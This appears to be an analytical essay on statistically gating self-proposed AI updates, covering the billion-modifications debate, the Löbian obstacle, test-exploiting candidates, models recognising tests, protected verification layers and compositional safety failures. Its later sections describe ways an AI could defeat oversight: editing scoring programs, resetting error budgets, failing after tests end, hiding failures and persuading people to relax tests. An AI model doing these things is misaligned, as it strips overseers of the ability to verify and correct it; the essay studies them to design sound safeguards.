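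An experiment with an agent that writes data-analysis code shows how a shortage of evidence can stop progress. Three methods of generating changes produced 96 outputs each. On tasks held out for a later audit, between 26% and 39% of each method's outputs appeared to meet the targets, but the gate approved only two of the 288. Repeated runs showed with 95% confidence that one rejected change improved the overall audit score by at least 5.6 points. The gate required a gain of five points from previously failed tasks. The estimated gain was 14.6 points, but with only 48 validation tasks, the lower confidence limit was 3.8.

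### Which limits more evidence can remove

The 93.3% ceiling comes from the acceptance rule, since a different rule can approve improvements above it. The restriction to a small region around one safe version also comes from the gate, and engineers can move past it by verifying a new starting point. Scrivens's ceiling on acceptances comes from finite evidence, because it already assumes the best possible test of each measurement. The finite number of acceptances in Wu and colleagues' proposition also comes from finite evidence. Wang and colleagues' limit comes from both the acceptance rule and finite evidence, since a smaller $\tau$ would raise it but only more validation cases can reduce $\varepsilon$.

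Updates can continue with more evidence, but how much is needed depends on the size of the improvements. For gains of a fixed size, the number of test cases per candidate grows only logarithmically. Such gains can't continue forever on a fixed score with a maximum. For example, a score can rise by five percentage points at most 20 times between 0% and 100%.

Gains can continue indefinitely if they keep getting smaller, for example if each accepted update halves the remaining gap. After ten such updates, the gap is 1,024 times smaller and the minimum number of runs in the harness theorem is 1,024 times larger. The amount of testing that the same paper proves sufficient for the second rule grows faster. The number of tasks and the number of runs on each task both grow roughly with the square of $1/u$, so after ten updates each would be about a million times larger, and the total number of runs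 would be about a trillion times larger. A manufacturer with a fixed testing capacity would have to wait longer and longer between updates.

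## Updates that an AI system proposes or applies to itself

The bounds so far mostly leave open who writes the updates. The furnace manufacturer could let an AI system write them, and an AI system could also change its own prompts, tools or training. Software can propose changes much faster than engineers can, so the number of updates could become enormous. The best-known argument about self-modification starts from the premise that there will be very many updates.

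### The billion-modifications argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that an AI system might modify itself a billion times while becoming far more intelligent. If each modification has its own chance of corrupting the system's goals, regardless of what happened before, the total risk is close to 100%. He called the risk at each step *conditionally independent* and concluded that developers need methods that don't add a new risk with every modification. He considered proof the obvious candidate, because the conclusion of a long chain of proofs is about as reliable as the axioms it starts from. He thought failure was nearly certain without something like proof, though he didn't claim that proof would make a system perfectly safe.

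Whether the total risk comes close to certainty depends on the risk of each modification. Over a billion modifications, a constant risk of one in 100 million gives a total of 99.995%, but one in a trillion gives only 0.1%. The risk can also shrink quickly enough from one modification to the next that the sum of the risks is finite, as Wu and colleagues point out. So the dispute is about whether any method can make the risk per modification small enough.

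*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced a 2013 draft on research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, called statistical testing unsuitable for modifications that could cause catastrophic failure. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, objected in the online discussion that some statistical methods have error probabilities as low as $10^{-100}$. Yudkowsky replied that ruling out failures that rare would generally take $10^{100}$ trials, and that these would have to match real use exactly. Steinhardt answered that far fewer samples can show that two averages differ by at most 0.01, with an error probability of $10^{-100}$.

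They were both right, but about different claims. With about 4.6 million independent paired tests, the chance of misjudging the average difference between two versions' scores by more than one percentage point is below $10^{-100}$. But it takes about $3\times10^{100}$ tests to show with 95% confidence that a version fails on fewer than one in $10^{100}$ demands. Corruption of a system's goals is a rare catastrophic failure, so Yudkowsky's number is the relevant one unless developers know something about the system's structure that makes such failures easier to find.

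Yudkowsky said he would accept a statistical method with an error of $10^{-100}$ if its assumptions were true, but he doubted that they would be. I think this is the stronger half of his reply, though proofs also depend on assumptions that can fail. The computer that checks a proof malfunctions far more often than once in $10^{100}$ runs, and the theorem may leave out something important about the world.

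Steinhardt also suggested a guarantee that doesn't rely on formal proof. Let $X_t$ be some measure of the system's safety after $t$ changes, between 0 and 1, where 0 means a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Suppose the system makes only changes that don't lower the expected value of this measure:

$$E[X_{t+1}\mid\text{everything known at }t]\ge X_t.$$

Because $X$ never exceeds 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is still above zero. A system whose $X$ starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never reaching zero, even if every change carries some risk.

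Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the same questions with MIRI, spelled out this argument and objected that it restates the goal without showing how to reach it. The objection is correct, because the probability of never failing, revised as evidence comes in, is itself a measure with this property. Finding such a measure is therefore no easier than showing that the system has a good chance of never failing. Steinhardt still thought the restatement useful, because it suggests taking a risk only when the system expects to learn enough from it to reduce later risks.

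### When a system has to trust its successors

A system might install a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe. The natural proof is that the successor will also act only on what it has proved safe, but this guarantees safety only if whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the original system can't prove this in general, because *Löb's theorem* implies that a consistent proof system of this kind can't prove in general that its own proofs are correct.

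This problem is the *Löbian obstacle* in the title of the 2013 draft, which studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. Steinhardt thought developers could avoid the obstacle by choosing modifications simple enough to verify one at a time with existing program analysis methods. Fallenstein answered that the first system in a long chain can't examine the design of the millionth, so it needs a general reason to trust whatever its successors build.

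Steinhardt's answer is enough if an outside checker examines every update before it goes into use, because the checker never has to vouch for itself or for versions that don't exist yet. Fallenstein's problem arises when nobody outside the chain of versions can check the later ones.

### Tens of changes instead of a billion

In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano suggested that only tens of changes matter, even in the most extreme case. Ten successive improvements of 30% multiply a system's efficiency by $1.3^{10}$, or nearly 14, and a system that much better at designing AI would soon make the earlier work obsolete.

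The arithmetic supports him on improvements. A millionfold gain in efficiency takes 53 improvements of 30% each. A billion improvements of one part in a million each would multiply efficiency by about $10^{434}$, so a billion modifications can't all be noticeable improvements.

Developers can also collect small changes and install them together. Christiano estimated that waiting until the changes add up to a 30% gain in efficiency slows progress by less than 25%, because even just before the installation, the old version has $1/1.3$, or 77%, of the new one's efficiency.

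Compounding limits only the number of changes that make a system more capable. An agent that saves a note after every task may update its memory thousands of times without becoming more capable overall, and each note can affect what it does later. Batching reduces the number of these updates only if the agent can wait to use the notes.

Christiano also argued that splitting a change into many small ones doesn't make failure overwhelmingly likely. Ordinary software releases contain many small features, and the failures of related changes are highly correlated. If a release of 1,000 edits has a 1% risk of failure, it would be wrong to assign that risk to each edit and conclude that the release is almost certain to fail. This argument holds if all the edits are deployed together, but if they are deployed one at a time, the system also runs 999 intermediate versions, any of which could fail in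 its own way.

The rest of his case concerns how easily developers would notice a dangerous bug. He thought it would take a very specific kind of bug to change what a system is trying to achieve while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended. He argued that earlier versions could watch later ones at work, and that an unforeseen situation would be unlikely to disable several supervising systems at once. He also thought that AI design, unlike computer security, generally has no attacker searching for improbable inputs that break a program.

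This last assumption now looks like the weakest part of the argument. When an AI system generates thousands of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the search can find flaws in the test much as an attacker would, even without any intent to cheat.

### Candidates that exploit the test

The scoring program in the controller's test rig might read the valve's position from a log. One candidate in 1,000 writes "open" in the log whatever the valve does, so it gets a perfect score on harmless fluctuations. An engineer who submits a candidate at random has a 0.1% chance of submitting one of this kind, while an AI system that generates 5,000 candidates and submits the highest-scoring one has a 99.3% chance.

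The gate then tests this candidate on new fluctuations, and the candidate gets a perfect score again. A larger sample or a stricter error level would not make the gate reject it, because the recorded score is in fact higher. Under the theorem behind the Statistical Gödel Machine, accepting the candidate does not count as a false acceptance if the developers defined the score by the log.

Research on language models has found a gradual version of this effect. Sengupta cites 2023 work in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised systems against a learned model of which answers are good. The gap between the learned score and a better standard grew roughly in proportion to the square root of a measure of how far the system had moved from its starting point. Repeated updates that optimise against the same scorer can therefore widen the gap even if no single update looks suspicious.

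Cheating by a model can change a measurement by far more than sampling error does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. A confidence interval around either estimate would not account for this roughly 25-fold difference, because it comes from the choice of scoring rule.

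### Systems that recognise tests

A system can also pass honestly scored tests by behaving better when it recognises them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the training cut the rate of this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made them behave better. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

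Let $r$ be the share of tests that a system recognises as tests, and suppose it never fails on those. A version with failure probability $p$ then passes $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^{(1-r)n}$ instead of $(1-p)^n$. To get the same evidence, testers need $1/(1-r)$ times as many tests. If the controller recognised 99% of its tests, they would need 1.84 billion tests per version instead of the 18.4 million from the total risk calculation.

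The correction requires an upper limit on $r$, which is hard to justify. A model's written reasoning may mention only some of the tests that it recognises. Testing in shadow mode helps because the demands are real, but a system might still tell that its decisions have no effect.

The danger that a candidate recognises a test is different from the danger of having an AI system propose updates. An AI system could write a simple controller that has no way of recognising a test. But when an AI system updates itself, the candidate is also an AI system and might recognise the test.

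### A verification layer the system cannot change

A system can defeat its gate most directly by altering it. It could edit the scoring program, read the test cases in advance or change the record of how much error budget remains. Even an accidental restart of the record can break the guarantee. Suppose the gate divides a 5% budget by testing the $k$-th candidate at level $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, but the record returns to the first level after every ten candidates. If the gate tests 1,000 useless candidates and each has exactly the permitted chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 99%, compared with at most 5% if the record is intact.

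Wu and colleagues therefore allow updates to change the model, its training procedure or the code it uses for its tasks, but not the *protected verification layer*, which contains the evaluator, access to the test data, the statistical test and the record of the budget. The theorem assumes that this layer applies the stated rule correctly.

A developer may eventually need to change the layer too, for example because the score no longer measures what matters. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument that the new rule is valid. A candidate's success under the old rule is not grounds for changing the rule. They also require consistent accounting of the risk, so if the gate has already used 3 percentage points of a 5% risk budget, 2 points are left for later attempts under the new rule.

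The changes to the layer also have risks of their own. Let $r_j$ be the probability that change $j$ to the layer makes its later decisions invalid. Either at least one of these changes goes wrong, or the layer stays valid and the original guarantee applies. By the union bound,

$$P(\text{any false acceptance})\le\delta+\sum_j r_j.$$

Ten changes to the layer with a 1% risk each could therefore add ten percentage points to a 5% budget. The layer's own test results can't show that these risks are small, because a broken layer may still report no problems. The evidence has to come from outside the layer, for example from independent reviewers or a proof about the new code.

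A system that changes how it trains itself creates a further problem. Wu and colleagues distinguish testing one trained model from testing the procedure that produced it. Suppose a new training procedure produces a good model 90% of the time. Even if the first model is good and passes its tests, there is only a 35% chance that the next ten are all good if the developer doesn't test them. The developer has to test every model or collect enough separate training runs to test the procedure. Even then, the test measures improvement in the current score, and an update can raise this score while making the system worse at finding later improvements.

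Even if the verification layer's files are protected, a system could still weaken the layer by persuading the people allowed to edit it to relax a test. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski argues that a highly capable system must also have no motive to modify or remove its safeguards, whether by changing itself or by manipulating people. The paper sketches basic mathematical results on which properties of an agent persist when it can make such changes.

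### How one system implements the gate

In SEA, an agent architecture that Sengupta released in July 2026, the underlying language model stays frozen. The system can change only its harness and how often it uses each of several written strategy instructions. Control programs outside the agent decide on each change and record the decision with the error budget it used.

For changes to the harness, the frozen model proposes an edit, such as a different limit on the number of steps per task. The gate runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It calculates a lower confidence limit, $L$, on the average gain in reward, and accepts the edit if

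$$L-\varepsilon W\ge-\tau.$$

The term $\varepsilon W$ accounts for how the edit may change the data the system will later work on. $W$ is the *Wasserstein distance* between the two sets of rewards, the average amount by which the rewards must move to turn one set into the other. The factor $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to changes in the system, and $\tau$ is a small permitted loss.

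Suppose the new harness raises every reward by 0.10, so $W$ is 0.10, and suppose $L$ is 0.03 and $\tau$ is zero. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the corrected gain is 0.01 and the gate accepts the edit. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, it is $-0.02$ and the gate rejects the same edit. The average gain can never exceed $W$, and $L$ is below the average gain, so at $\varepsilon=1$ the gate can't accept any edit. The result therefore depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, which Sengupta sets by hand, and he acknowledges that the system can't estimate it during use with any guarantee of validity. A $\tau$ above zero would create the opposite problem by allowing bio-creep.

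The gate's error budget has no fixed end. Attempt $k$ gets the level

$$\delta_k=\frac{\delta_0}{3.39\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)},$$

and the levels add up to $\delta_0$. Sengupta points out that a more obvious formula, with 2 in place of 3.39, would spend 1.69 times the budget. This is a good example of a fault in the verification layer that ordinary test results would be unlikely to reveal.

The gate also widens its error margin if the old harness's results show a trend over time, and it keeps the old harness when the evidence is unclear. Sengupta describes this combination of published methods as "an empirical construct we do not prove safe". The gate may reject every edit indefinitely.

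His main experiments used 52 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified and left this gate out, so they can't show whether it works. One round of the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes for the other scheduled controllers together. GPT-5.5 solved 34 problems with most of SEA's other methods switched on, and 29 in the same setup with those methods switched off.

Sengupta also ran the gate by itself once. GPT-5.5 solved 36 problems in that run, more than in any other configuration, but the gate had accepted no edits, so he attributes the difference between 36 and 29 to chance. A rule that keeps any edit followed by a higher score would keep an edit after a chance gain of this size.

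The gain from 29 to 34 solved problems could also be chance. Every configuration solved the same 17 of the 52 problems and none solved another 10, so results varied on only 25. If each of those were a coin flip, the difference between two identical runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 problems. A second model, GLM 5.2, improved from 24 to 28, which is slightly more encouraging, but each configuration was again run only once.

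A separate part of SEA repairs the harness when the model's edits to code fail to apply. One obvious-looking repair was to remove formatting marks that the model had copied by mistake. The system tried this repair on 34 recorded failures, but it fixed none of them, and the system didn't adopt it. This was a single case, but it shows that a test that takes little effort can catch a wrong guess about the cause of a failure.

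### Updates that are harmful only in combination

Even a well-protected gate can miss a danger if it tests each update separately. An agent might have a rule that lets members of a group use the bank accounts stored in its memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the memory. Each is harmless by itself, but together they give Bob access to the account.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such combinations in agents based on the language model Qwen3-32B. They used published methods to generate updates to the agents' memory, prompts, skills and tools, and none came from an attacker. For each task and pair of updates, they compared the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. A pair was eligible only if the original agent was safe and each update alone left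 it safe and able to do its task.

They counted a failure when only the agent with both updates broke a safety rule. A model that misbehaves occasionally could produce this result by chance, so they also examined its actions for evidence that the combination caused the failure. They ran a similar test with three updates, where the agent first had to be safe with no updates, with each update alone and with each pair.

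| Set of tasks | Eligible pairs | Harmful pairs | Eligible triples | Harmful triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | too few to test | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The 43 harmful pairs and 18 harmful triples show that the problem exists, but the percentages are weak evidence of how common it is. Zhang and colleagues state that they didn't try to estimate its frequency in deployed systems. The 157 AgentDojo pairs are far from independent observations, because they all come from 60 variants of one refund task, combined with one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update.

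Even the lowest rate would matter over a long sequence of updates. Ten updates form 45 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1.5% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful pair would be about 50%. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. With 100 stored items in each of three components, there are 1.03 million combinations of two or three items from different components, and each new item adds another 10,200.

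This danger doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' theorem, which requires the gate to test the exact version that will go into use. If updates A and B each pass against the original agent and the developer then installs both, nobody has tested the combined version. Under the theorem's protocol, B's test has to start from the agent that already contains A. Christiano's packages of small changes likewise need to be tested as a whole.

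Testing the whole agent can still miss a combination that the test tasks don't activate. On the AgentDojo tasks, a method that re-evaluates the whole harness missed six of the 22 harmful pairs. Zhang and colleagues instead propose a monitor that keeps a map of possible interactions between stored items and checks an action when all the items in one interaction become active. The monitor missed two harmful pairs on AgentDojo, none on Agent-SafetyBench and one on Agent Security Bench.

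The monitor checked between 20% and 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. These results are probably optimistic, because the monitor judged safety by the same criteria that the experiment used to count failures, which a deployed monitor would not have. The monitor also misses any interaction that isn't on its map.

### When the proposer is an AI, and when the tester is too

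A test can still be valid when an AI system proposes the update. The table shows what the main methods require in that case, and what happens if the system also controls the tests.

| Method | Only the proposer is an AI | The AI also controls the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Error budget for false acceptances | Holds if each test is valid whatever the proposer has learned | Fails, because the AI can change the score or restart the budget |
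| Reuse of a test set with pass-or-fail answers | Holds if the proposer sees only those answers | Fails, because the AI can see the test cases |
| Bound on failures in use, $M/(en)$ | Holds if candidates fail as often in tests as in use | Fails, because the AI can choose easy demands or overlook failures |
| Belief that an update is no worse | Needs a record of similar changes by the same proposer | Fails unless someone else checked that record |
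| Stopping at the first noticed failure | Holds if people can notice failures and stop the system | Fails if the AI controls the monitoring and doesn't report failures |
| Proof of a fixed property | Holds whoever wrote the update | Holds if an independent program checks the proof |

The bound $M/(en)$ covers every possible failure probability, so it holds whether the candidate came from a careful engineer or from an AI system trying to cause harm. However, a malicious proposer could write a controller that checks the date and starts to fail after the tests are over, and the bound doesn't cover that.

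When a system changes how it proposes updates, its past record becomes weaker evidence that the next update will be no worse than the current version. A proof is more robust, because a simple program can check it without relying on the system that found it. Developers still have to make sure that the proved property is the one they need.

Some AI control over testing is hard to avoid, because people can't judge millions of results. SEA has the model write its own tests for each programming problem, using only the description of the bug. The system keeps only tests that fail on the unrepaired code, and a separate official test is used to check the final repair. Sengupta acknowledges that a bad repair can pass the model's own tests and a good one can fail them. If the model misunderstands the description, it may write a wrong repair and a test that the repair passes.

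Using a second AI system to test updates helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the system proposing them. If 10% of proposed updates are bad and the tester misses a tenth of those, 1% of proposed updates will be bad and still pass. If the tester shares the proposer's misunderstanding, all the bad updates could pass, which is 10% of those proposed. A model's approval of updates proposed by a copy of itself is therefore weak evidence that they are good, however many tests it runs.

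If people review a random sample of 300 of the tester's passes and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its passes are wrong. That may be good enough for comparing average scores when an update improves them by five points, but it is far too weak for the controller's 18.4 million failure-free tests, because a 1% error rate would allow 184,000 missed failures.
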